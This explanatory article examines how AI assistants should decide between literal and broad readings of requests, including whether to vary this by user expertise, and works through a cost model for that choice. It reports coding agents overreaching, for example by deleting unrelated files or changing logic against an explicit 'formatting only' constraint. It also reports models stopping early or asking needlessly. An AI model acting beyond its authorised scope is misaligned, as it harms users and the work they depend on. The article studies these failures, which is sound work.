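# How AI assistants can adapt their reading of instructions to each user and their expertise

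## What interpretive latitude is and how it can differ between users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and respond with text or, increasingly, with actions such as editing files, running commands and booking hotels. People rarely put everything they want into a request, so an assistant has to decide how far to go beyond the words. It can do this the same way for everyone or vary its approach from person to person. People disagree about whether varying it is better.

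Suppose two people ask an AI assistant to "clean up this function". The function adds up the prices in a customer's order. Its indentation is uneven, and its loop stops one item short, so it leaves the last item out of every total. The first person maintains the code and knows about the loop. A colleague is already fixing it in a separate change, along with the invoices that depend on it, and she wants only the formatting fixed so that a reviewer can approve the result at a glance. The second person is a beginner who wrote the function last night. His totals are wrong, he can't see why, and "clean up" is the closest phrase he knows for "make this work".

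The same four words can fairly be read in two ways, and each reading fails one of the two people who wrote them. If the assistant fixes only the indentation, the maintainer is satisfied, but the beginner has a tidy function that still gives wrong totals. If it also repairs the loop, the beginner gets what he wanted, but the maintainer gets a change of behaviour hidden inside a formatting change, which will conflict with her colleague's work.

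### Latitude and its two failures

Interpretive latitude is how far an assistant may depart from or add to the literal wording of a request to serve what it thinks the user wants. Too little latitude leads to over-literal failure, in which the assistant does what the words say but misses something the user wanted. Too much leads to overreach, in which it adds, changes or assumes something the user did not want.

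Developers of assistants warn against reading instructions either too literally or too liberally. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, describes the behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and gives an example of each error. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal an answer. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content, so substantive edits would be too liberal. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider intent and context as well as literal wording, but never to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the assistant may suggest how to approach the peer but may not message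 the peer itself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and do not list this rule among the changes.

Research papers have their own terms for the same two mistakes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models read indirect language, describes an over-literal answer as "technically correct" but missing what the user meant. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes the principle that a literal reading can satisfy a request on a technicality and fail the person entirely. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "overeager" for an agent that does more than the user asked on a harmless task, for instance by deleting unrelated files. They treat this as a problem of authorization, separate from lack of capability. By that distinction, if the assistant tries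 to repair the beginner's loop and breaks it further, it has read his request correctly but done the work badly.

Interpretive latitude is hardest to judge when the wording of a request leaves room for different readings. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates what developers explicitly instruct from what they intend, and sorts the resulting failures into several kinds. One is "Self-Initiated Overreach", in which the agent acts beyond the stated scope. Another is "Misread Developer Intent", which includes the case of a developer who asked for pagination, meaning buttons to move between pages, and got an endlessly scrolling list. The request did not say which kind was meant, so the agent had to assume, and a wrong assumption counts as overreach even when the agent has done no extra work. The paper has a further category for agents that break an explicit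 constraint. If a maintainer writes "formatting only, leave the logic alone", an assistant that repairs a loop has also overreached, but it could have avoided the mistake without inferring anything about her.

How much latitude an assistant has depends on more than the user. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a rubric for judging coding agents that allows more latitude for a vague mandate ("fix the build") than for a precise one ("fix this test"). The judge must also consider which systems the agent touches, since a mistake in a local copy of the code is easier to undo than one in a shared system. An assistant could follow all of this and still treat every user alike. The question of whether latitude should also differ between users arises when the request and the stakes are the same, which is why the maintainer and the beginner send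 identical words.

A uniform policy gives every user the same degree of latitude, but it need not be crude. OpenAI's Model Spec has the assistant assume by default that a user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, which rules out many absurd readings. This default does not help much here, because the maintainer and the beginner are both reasonable and want different things. Anthropic has a better uniform answer. It wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix, though not necessarily to repair them. In the example, the assistant would fix the indentation, leave the loop alone and add a sentence about it. The maintainer would lose a few seconds reading that sentence, while the beginner would learn what is causing his problem but have to send one more message.

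Any per-user scheme should be compared with this middle course. Reading each user correctly clearly beats a policy that always edits too much or too little, so comparing it only with those extremes is unfair to uniform policies. The middle course also has drawbacks. A beginner may not understand the sentence about the loop, and a maintainer who sends a hundred such requests a week may tire of being told what she knows.

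### Three ways to vary latitude by user

The most direct way to set an assistant's latitude is for the user or the product's developer to state it, through a control or a standing instruction such as "change only what I name". Current products offer several such settings. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) lists "adjustable proactiveness levels" among the mechanisms that researchers should develop. A single level may be too coarse, however. OpenAI says that an assistant and a user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which includes the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user will accept (money spent, data accessed) and the points at which the assistant must stop for approval. A user could easily want to give the assistant wide latitude in choosing sub-goals but still require it to stop often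 for approval.

Interface researchers call a system "adaptable" when the user changes its behaviour in this way. The user can see the setting and knows who chose it. But she must know in advance what she will want, and the people who would gain most from a setting may be the least able to choose it. The beginner does not know that his function has a bug and is not just messy, so he would have little reason to switch on an option called "fix bugs you notice". *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) explains more generally why requests like his leave things out. Much of what people intend is tacit and hard to put into words, and because assistants seem fluent, users often suppose that they will fill in the missing goals by themselves.

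An adaptive system changes its own behaviour to suit the user, for example by learning from past corrections. Suppose the maintainer has twice undone an extra edit and written "just the formatting, please". The assistant may conclude that she wants a narrow reading and keep to it next time. Forming this inferred preference takes no extra work from her, but her corrections are weak evidence of how broadly it applies. She may object to all changes of logic, or only to changes in this file, or only to changes during the week before a release. A user who corrects nothing is even harder to read, since silence may mean that they approve, weren't paying attention, or fixed the result by hand. Tang and colleagues leave silent rejections and direct edits out of their study because chat logs do not show them, and an assistant that learns only from the conversation will miss them too.

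The third way is to estimate the user's expertise from the wording of the request or from a user profile, meaning whatever the system stores or assumes about the person. Of the three, only this one could work the first time someone uses the system, if they haven't set any preferences. The wording doesn't help in the opening example, because both people typed the same thing, but a profile or the surrounding files might distinguish them. In other cases the wording does differ between users. For example, a request to "normalise the whitespace, no semantic changes" suggests that the user knows what a semantic change is.

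The assistant must first infer the user's expertise from the wording, then decide how much latitude that expertise calls for. The second step gets less attention than it should. Even a perfect estimate of expertise doesn't settle it, because expertise can plausibly be a reason for more latitude or for less. The maintainer wants a narrow reading because she knows what else depends on the function. Another expert might want a broad one because he can check any edit in a minute and throw it away. The beginner needs a broad reading to get his bug fixed at all, but he is also the person least able to notice a bad edit.

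### Domain expertise, tool experience and the taste for control

The word "expert" can cause confusion because it covers at least two kinds of knowledge. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject. It depends on both the person and the task, so a tax lawyer may have it for a question about trusts but not for a spreadsheet formula. Tool experience is how much a person has used a given assistant, whatever they know about the subject.

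Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, distinguish skill with AI from knowledge of the task when they compare their work with earlier studies. The productivity studies they cite dealt with experience in the field where people were using AI, while they measure skill with AI and not what users know about the task. Skill is also not quite the same as experience with AI, since a person can use an assistant daily for a year and learn little about directing it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) likewise treats domain knowledge and AI literacy as separate traits. It examines their effects singly and together because earlier research had done little to settle whether one makes up for a lack of the other, reinforces it or weakens its effect. Skill with AI itself includes separate abilities. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026),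 a review of ways to measure it, describes a person who manages an agent safely through a familiar workflow but could not explain how the underlying model is built.

Suppose a structural engineer with thirty years of practice started using an AI assistant last week. When she asks about a steel beam, she has a lot of domain expertise but little experience with the tool. She may write to the assistant as she would to a junior colleague, or type three words as if into a search engine, and neither would show how much she knows about beams. A first-year student who has used the same assistant every day for two years is in the opposite position. His requests are well organized, with constraints and examples, but he cannot tell whether the answer is safe to build. An assistant that mistook polished phrasing for domain expertise would misjudge both users, and misjudging the student is more dangerous.

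Neither kind of knowledge determines how much a person likes to decide for themselves. This taste for control is one kind of interaction preference, a preference about how the assistant helps (when it should ask, confirm, explain or act) rather than what the result should contain. Tang and colleagues report that some developers told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, while others told them to mark a task as done only after explicit approval. We can't tell from these instructions which developers knew more. Our engineer might want to approve every figure, while an equally experienced colleague might want a finished calculation by noon. An assistant would need evidence that taste for control and expertise go together in practice before using one as a rough guide to the other.

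### Latitude and style

Latitude concerns what the assistant does, and it can vary independently of how the assistant presents its work, including the tone, length and difficulty of an explanation. For example, the assistant could fix only the indentation for both users, but give the maintainer a one-line summary and the beginner three friendly paragraphs on why indentation matters. The explanations would be tailored to each user, but the latitude would be the same, and the beginner's totals would still be wrong. The assistant could also vary only the latitude, by sending both users the same terse line but repairing the loop only for the beginner.

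OpenAI gives an example of adapting style to a user without changing substance. A shop's customer-service assistant receives a user's stored communication preferences, and the developer has told it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything in them that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a request for a thank-you at the end of each reply and a demand that the assistant grant any shipping discount the user requests. When the user requests free shipping, the correct response is to refuse it and thank the user.

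The border is not always so clear. An assistant that offers five words for "happy" gives a longer answer because it has read the request loosely. The sentence warning about the faulty loop is also a small use of latitude, since nobody asked for it, though it leaves the code unchanged. A useful test is whether the user gets a different result or a different account of the same result.

Many studies of tailoring to expertise vary only the length or difficulty of the explanations given to novices and experts, then measure which ones people prefer or learn from. These studies can show that a system can recognise a novice and that doing so is worthwhile for some purposes, but not whether novices want more or fewer unrequested edits than experts do.

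### Two rival expectations

The disagreement over per-user latitude is older than language models. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) traces it through research on human-computer interaction. Ben Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, in which people act on what they see on the screen, feel in control and can predict what the system will do. Pattie Maes argued that software was becoming too complex for that and people would have to delegate to agents, which should be personalised, adaptive and proactive. Eric Horvitz later called the opposition a "false dichotomy". His Lookout system guessed calendar events from a user's email and let the user confirm or refine each guess.

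Someone on Maes's side would expect per-user latitude to reduce both kinds of failure at once. Under a uniform policy, a looser reading helps people like the beginner but hurts people like the maintainer, and a stricter reading does the reverse. An assistant that can tell the two apart avoids this trade-off by reading his instructions loosely and hers strictly. The argument is sound only if the assistant tells them apart often enough, and if the gain is larger than what a uniform policy could get by fixing the indentation and mentioning the bug.

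The rival expectation, closer to Shneiderman's, is that per-user latitude mainly makes the assistant harder to predict. Two colleagues can type the same words and get different edits. One person can also get different edits in March and June because the assistant has revised its estimate of her in between. She can no longer learn what a phrase will do, and when the result surprises her, she cannot easily tell whether her wording or her profile caused it. Kaur and colleagues list misinference and opaque adaptation among the risks of agents that remember their users. Anthropic concedes that, for assistants in general, good judgement adapts to new situations better than fixed rules do, but less predictably. A uniform policy that relies on judgement is therefore not perfectly predictable either, and the question is how much less predictable the assistant becomes when its judgement also takes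 the user into account.

Both expectations could be right. An assistant might fail less often but in ways its users are less able to foresee, and a user who cannot foresee failures has to check everything, which offsets some of the gain. Counting only successes or only complaints about overreach will not reveal this problem. The objection about predictability applies less to an explicit setting than to the other two methods, because a user who chose "formatting only" knows what to expect, provided that the assistant follows the setting.

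## Product documents: the settings users and developers have now

An explicit setting makes an assistant predictable to the person who chose it, but in current products that person is often not the user. Developers and users control an assistant's latitude mostly through written instructions. A developer who builds a product on Claude or GPT writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user usually can't see. Many products also let users write standing instructions and choose modes or levels from a menu. Anthropic and OpenAI publish developer guides that describe these controls and suggest wording.

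### Acting or only suggesting

According to Anthropic, Claude reads instructions fairly literally by default. *Prompting best practices*, as of November 2026, advises developers to ask explicitly if they want Claude to do more than a task strictly requires. For example, it suggests following "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request to include as many relevant features as possible and go beyond the basics.

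Claude may also interpret requests literally. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes suggest changes without making them, even if the user wanted them made. The company recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. Many people phrase orders as polite questions, and for them a list of ideas is too literal a response, though it is the right one for a user who wants to see the options first.

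Anthropic gives developers two sample instructions for whether Claude should act or advise. Under `default_to_action`, Claude makes changes by default. When the user's intent is unclear, it infers the most useful likely action and goes ahead, using its tools to find missing details. Under `do_not_act_before_instructions`, Claude changes files only when clearly told to, and it responds to ambiguous requests with information, research and recommendations. Both samples belong in the system prompt, so the developer's choice applies to every user of the product unless the developer also builds a way to switch between them.

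Neither sample would help much with the maintainer and the beginner who both typed "clean up this function". Under `default_to_action`, Claude might well decide that the most useful action is to repair the loop, which suits him but not her. Under `do_not_act_before_instructions`, it would still edit, since both of them asked for an edit, but it would have no guidance on whether the request includes the loop. The samples cover whether Claude should act but not how much it should change, so a developer or user has to specify that separately.

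### From "eagerness" to initiative

OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. Its 2025 *GPT-5 prompting guide* used "eagerness" for the balance between acting unprompted and waiting for explicit guidance. To reduce eagerness, developers could lower the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how hard the model thinks and how readily it uses tools, or limit its searching to two tool calls. To increase it, they could raise the reasoning effort and instruct the model never to stop when uncertain, but to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and record it for the user to read afterwards.

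OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model in late 2026, as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. It also acknowledges that the model may stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI's sample prompts are therefore written to make the model act. One has it treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. Another has it finish everything the user has already authorised before asking anything, so that the user approves a concrete result. For example, it would build a complete website and ask only before publishing it. The same polite question could lead to edits in one product and only ideas in another, depending on which prompts their developers copied.

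OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide to an earlier model, draws a useful distinction between personality and collaboration style. Personality is how the assistant sounds, including its warmth, formality and humour. Collaboration style is how it works, including when it asks questions or makes assumptions and how proactive it is. These are close to style and latitude. But the guide's sample block headed "Personality" mixes the two. It describes an approachable, steady tone and then instructs the model to prefer making progress over stopping for clarification. A developer who copies the block for its tone also sets the product's latitude, perhaps without noticing.

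The same block has the model assume that every user is competent. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6, however, has the model adjust the level of its explanation in technical writing to what the user seems to know. None of the sample prompts has the model make broader or narrower changes because the user seems to be an expert.

### What each kind of control changes

Current controls fall into five kinds, and most of them leave the reading of a request alone.

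| Control | Who usually sets it | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, such as a system prompt, a project file or a user's custom instructions | Developer, project team or user | Anything the text covers, including interpretation |
| Planning mode | User | When the assistant may start making changes |
| Approval mode | User or developer | Which actions need the user's consent |
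| Effort level | Developer or user | Thoroughness: how much the model thinks, searches and checks |
| Style preset | User or developer | Tone, length and format |

In a planning mode, the assistant shows what it intends to do before it edits anything. This doesn't improve its first reading of the instructions, but it lets the user correct a misreading easily. The maintainer could quickly delete "repair the loop" from a plan. The beginner would have to understand the plan to benefit, though he might first learn of his bug from a line about a loop that stops early.

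An approval mode controls whether an assistant can apply edits without the user's review. In an example from the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user has selected an "auto-apply code" option and asks ChatGPT to fix a memory leak, and the corrected code appears directly in the user's editor. The option doesn't determine which edits the fix should include. An assistant can misread the request with the option on or off, but the mistake reaches the code sooner when it is on.

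Permission can still affect interpretation if the developer tells the model about it. According to OpenAI, the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, did this when it tuned its system prompt for GPT-5. It told the model that its edits would appear as proposals, so they could be "quite proactive, as the user can always reject". This is a reasonable argument for more latitude, because overreach does little harm when the user can discard it. But the argument depends on users reading what they approve, and OpenAI warns that an assistant that asks for confirmation of trivial actions may train people to confirm everything.

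Anthropic also suggests lowering the effort level as a fallback when Claude Opus 4.6 explores too aggressively. An assistant that does less will probably overreach less, but it may also read fewer files. In the maintainer's case, it could have learned from the other files that invoices depend on the faulty total.

### What OpenAI lets users override

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users cannot change the rules at the top. Below these are defaults that a user must override explicitly, and at the bottom are "guidelines", which the model can set aside without any instruction. The 2025 edition lists contextual cues, background knowledge and user history among the grounds for doing so, which means an inferred preference is enough. OpenAI says it writes defaults because people would find a model less predictable if it worked out the right behaviour from general principles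 each time, even though it could in theory do so.

Under the 2025 edition, the assistant should respond to an unclear request with a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When taking actions, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the advice to state assumptions and ask questions among the guidelines of the February 2025 edition, so a user's evident impatience with questions could have been reason enough to ask fewer.

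OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes a passage that describes the problems with too little and too much latitude. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

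The new edition adds a section on how models should use context, memory and personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user wants to compare job offers. The model may apply a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. In the maintainer's case, the model would leave the loop alone and mention that her previous clean-ups covered only formatting. She could then see why the edit was narrow and ask for a broader one.

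OpenAI also wants models to interpret standing instructions by their purpose. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts an example in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check with him and place the order if he confirms, but it should order cupcakes for his child's class without asking. This behaviour is sensible, but it weakens the claim that an explicit setting tells the user exactly what to expect, because the assistant must still judge which cases the setting covers. thezvi would let people set rules for themselves that take real effort to override.

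OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can explicitly override. thezvi regrets the move but notes that it may change little, given what users could already authorise. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance too, because, Infobae reports, the way a model answers should suit each user, based on their feedback and context. OpenAI is more cautious about letting personalisation change the substance of an answer. A user who has called himself a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan account. According to Clubic, OpenAI does not want users to have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation.

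### Several choices on one dial

A single scale from "cautious" to "proactive" combines how much to change, when to ask and what to mention. That is too coarse for the maintainer, who may want narrow edits, no questions and a note about any bug the assistant notices.

The makers' sample prompts combine these choices too. OpenAI ends its prompt for postponing approval with an instruction not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. A developer might adopt the prompt just to stop the model asking permission for every small step. The fault in the beginner's loop is real, but the model now has to distinguish real faults from hypothetical risks, and if it does so badly, the beginner loses the one sentence explaining why his totals are wrong. An OpenAI sample prompt for editing text has a similar problem. It instructs GPT-5.5 to preserve a draft's structure and length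 and "quietly improve clarity, flow, and correctness". That suits many essays, but the maintainer doesn't want quiet corrections to her code.

For finer control, OpenAI's GPT-5 guide advised developers to set a separate threshold for each tool, so that a shopping assistant would ask the user sooner before paying than before searching. The Model Spec goes further by having the assistant and user agree on a scope of autonomy. In the 2025 edition's example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks for corrections. This takes the user a minute and could prevent an expensive mistake. It would be too much to ask for a four-word request about a function, yet many of the misreadings that annoy people happen in requests of about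 that size.

### The same words on a new model

The effect of a written setting depends on how the model interprets it, and makers replace their models every few months. Anthropic has a separate page of advice for each of its recent models. Its summary of how they differ lists literal instruction following for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, task scope for Opus 5, and initiative and scope for Sonnet 5.5. When Anthropic recommends a technique for a specific model, it asks developers to retest it before using it on another.

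Developers often write forceful instructions to overcome a weakness in one model, and a later model without that weakness can follow them too literally. Anthropic gives the example of "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", which developers wrote for models that used their tools too little. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and may overuse the tool, so Anthropic advises calmer wording. Cursor had the same problem with an instruction to be "THOROUGH" and get the "FULL picture" before replying, which had worked well with older models. OpenAI reports that on small tasks the instruction often led GPT-5 to search repeatedly for information it already had, until Cursor softened the language.

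OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models, not a drop-in replacement, and to start from the smallest prompt that works. Older prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track, and with GPT-5.5 that extra detail can make answers mechanical. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also warns about instructions that people have forgotten. The model is more sensitive to files such as `AGENTS.md`, which hold a team's standing instructions for coding agents, and unclear or conflicting guidance in them can make it stop work early. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file that made it pause, quote the relevant line and separate what the line requires from its own interpretation. If the model's account is accurate, the user can find the cause and remove it. This is much harder when the cause is an estimate of the user that the assistant has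 built up over months.

An explicit setting is therefore predictable for only one model at a time. A company can use test tasks to discover that a new model interprets "finish the job without asking" more broadly, but a person who typed that instruction into a settings box will probably find out from a bad edit. An assistant that learns from corrections might adjust to the new model without the user's help, but it would start from corrections the user made to the old one.

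### Who changes a default, and whether it works

These settings matter less if most people keep the defaults. Around 1990, Wendy Mackay studied how people customised office and workstation software, and found that lack of time was a common reason for leaving it unchanged. OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 give no figures for how many developers or users change the controls they describe. Usage logs record how often people turn on automatic approval, but that is a choice about permission, and a poor guide to how many people have ever told an assistant how broadly to interpret their instructions.

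People who change a setting are unlikely to be typical. They know it exists and have some idea of what they want from it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well it would work for beginners. Everyone else gets the same default, and its quality matters more to them than the range of alternatives.

Publishing a setting also does not guarantee that the model follows it. When OpenAI released the October 2026 Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Outsiders have trouble measuring how far the models fall short. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, the safety report OpenAI published with that coding model. The card covers protections against destroying data, but it does not clearly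 evaluate whether the model stays within an agreed scope or pauses for approval when it should.

OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec. Its alignment blog describes a method in which a second model grades each response using a short rubric. One rubric counts a response as compliant only if it consists of a single haiku, which the grader can check without information about the user. To grade an answer to "clean up this function", however, it would need to be told whether the request came from the maintainer or the beginner.

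## Theory: when a per-user reading beats one reading for everyone

An assistant that receives "clean up this function" has the same problem as the grader, because the right reading depends on who sent the request. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much knowing the sender is worth. In the model, the stakes are the same for every request, so users differ only in how often they want more than they literally ask for.

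### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that a user wants more than the words of a request say. If the assistant reads the request literally, it commits an over-literal failure with probability p, at a cost of c_u. If it reads the request broadly, it overreaches with probability 1 − p, at a cost of c_o. The broad reading is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × c_o is less than p × c_u, which is the same as

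p > c_o / (c_o + c_u)

Suppose overreach is three times as bad as an over-literal failure, because the user has to find and undo the extra change instead of just asking again. With c_o = 3 and c_u = 1, the assistant should go beyond the literal instruction only if it is more than 75% sure that the user wants it to.

The rule simplifies one from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, which depend on whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal it guessed. The expected utilities of acting and of not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, and they cross at the threshold. In his terms, c_o is what the user loses if the system acts on a goal she doesn't have, and c_u is what she loses if it fails to act on a goal she does have.

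Horvitz's LookOut system estimated the probability from the text of an email, using a classifier first trained on about 1,000 messages. The utilities had default values, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. LookOut therefore combined an explicit setting with an inference about the user. The user could state how bad a wrong guess would be for her, which she knows better than the system does, and the system estimated how likely a wrong guess was.

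The harm from acting or failing to act also varies with circumstances. Horvitz notes that unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to act does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats his analysis as one case of a more general rule, warns that a fixed threshold on probability alone may not be optimal when other features of the action vary. For example, a real assistant couldn't use the same 75% threshold for actions on a local file and on a shared database.

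### Two users, five policies

Suppose half of all requests come from people like the beginner, who want more than they ask for in 90% of their requests, and half from people like the maintainer, who want more in 30% of theirs. The beginner's rate is above the threshold and the maintainer's is below it.

| Policy | Over-literal failures | Overreach | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal for everyone | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
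| Broad for everyone | 0% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Literal or broad at random | 30% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Right reading for each user | 15% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Wrong user a quarter of the time | 22.5% | 12.5% | 0.6 |

If the assistant must give everyone the same reading, it should be literal, because the average p is 0.6. Choosing the better reading for each user halves the expected loss, from 0.6 to 0.3. Over-literal failures fall from 60% of requests to 15%, but overreach rises from zero to 5% because the beginner occasionally means exactly what he says.

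Personalization can lower the total loss without reducing both kinds of failure. A uniform policy that never goes beyond the user's words has no overreach for personalization to reduce. Compared with a uniform policy that picks a reading at random, personalization does reduce both kinds of failure. Anyone who reports that personalization "cut both kinds of failure" should therefore say which uniform policy they compared it with.

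Changing the threshold without knowing who is asking only trades one failure for the other. Switching from a literal to a broad reading for everyone removes 60 percentage points of over-literal failure and adds 40 of overreach. The beginner accounts for 45 of the points removed and 5 of those added, while the maintainer accounts for 15 and 35. An assistant that can tell the two apart can read broadly for the beginner and literally for the maintainer. In this model, that is the only advantage of a per-user reading, and it depends on having information about the user.

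### When the assistant mistakes one user for the other

The assistant will sometimes confuse them. If it does so with probability e and always acts on its guess, the average loss is 0.3 + 1.2e. The advantage over a literal reading for everyone disappears at e = 0.25. At that point the assistant still fails less often, on 35% of requests instead of 60%, but more of its failures are the serious kind.

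Treating the maintainer as the beginner adds 1.8 to the loss on her request, while treating the beginner as the maintainer adds only 0.6 to the loss on his. An assistant that can accurately estimate how reliable its guesses are can allow for this by reading broadly only when it puts the probability that the user is the beginner above 75%. If its estimate is never that high, it reads everyone literally and does no worse than the uniform policy. Personalization makes things worse only if the assistant is overconfident about who the user is, so the accuracy of its stated confidence matters as well as the accuracy of its guesses.

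### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask the user. Horvitz added this option to his model, which gives it two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. He also recommended that the system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. An assistant that fixes the indentation and mentions the loop follows the same principle.

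Suppose each question imposes a loss of k on the user and always settles what she wants. Asking everyone then gives a loss of k per request. A per-user reading without questions gives a loss of 0.3 even if the assistant always knows which user it is serving, because it still doesn't know what that user wants this time. Asking everyone is therefore better if k is below 0.3. If k is 0.4, the per-user reading is better only while the assistant confuses the users less than about 8% of the time. The case for personalization is thus much weaker against a uniform policy of asking when k is small than against a policy of always reading literally. It is stronger when k is large, as it may be for someone who sends a hundred small requests a week.

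Knowing the user also changes which questions are worth asking. An assistant that doesn't know the user reads literally and expects to lose 0.6 compared with knowing what the user wants, so a perfect answer to a clarifying question is worth up to 0.6. Once the assistant knows which user it has, that answer is worth only 0.3. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this expected loss "expected regret" and proposes that people decide whether to ask for clarification in much the same way, so that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

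Answers are less reliable in practice. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a person asked about a robot's failure answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts without asking and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The result also depends on the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 1, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%. With a penalty of 6, it should ask only when its accuracy is below 24%, and with a penalty of 10 it should never ask.

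Users can also correct an assistant after it acts, which makes asking beforehand less useful. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an assistant that uses a language model to propose and weigh several guesses about what the user wants. It then simulates the likely answer to a question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The paper tested it on ambiguous factual questions, in one version where the assistant's answer ended the conversation and another where the user could correct it. In tests with one small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. A language model simulated the users, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it is unclear how well it would work with real people.

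### Learning from a few corrections

If the assistant cannot ask every time, it has to estimate p from experience. A common way is to start with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability using two counts. A Beta(3,2) prior treats a new user as if the assistant had already seen five of her requests and she had wanted more than she said in three of them. The starting estimate of p is therefore 3/5, or 0.60, which is the average for the two users above.

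Suppose the maintainer sends four requests, and in only one of them does he want more than he says. The assistant adds one to the first count and three to the second, which gives Beta(4,5) and an estimate of 4/9, or 0.44. The estimate has fallen from 0.60, but the assistant behaves the same way because both values are below the threshold of 0.75. The beginner has to wait longer, because even if he wants more than he says in every request, the estimate only reaches 0.75 after three requests and passes it after the fourth.

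How fast the assistant learns depends on what it assumes about people in general. If it assumed that only the two kinds of user existed, then after the maintainer's four requests it would put the chance that she was the other kind below 1%, and its estimate would fall almost to 0.30. The assumption helps only if it is true, because the assistant would treat any third kind of user as one of the two.

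Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to start from what other people want. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, and 56.0% when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. But these preferences were about food and how to serve it, and how much latitude a user wants to give an assistant may be harder to predict from what other people want.

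### Why corrections mislead

The Beta calculation assumes that the assistant learns after each request whether the user wanted more. Usually it sees only the next message, if there is one. Silence is ambiguous, and a follow-up that corrects an over-literal reading can look like a new request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) describe a user who receives a plot and then asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user may have expected the label from the start or thought of it only after seeing the plot.

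Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with chatbots. Negative feedback was common in later messages and praise was rare, so an assistant that waits for approval will get little of it. The negative feedback was also hard to recognise automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback of any kind, even with their improved prompt.

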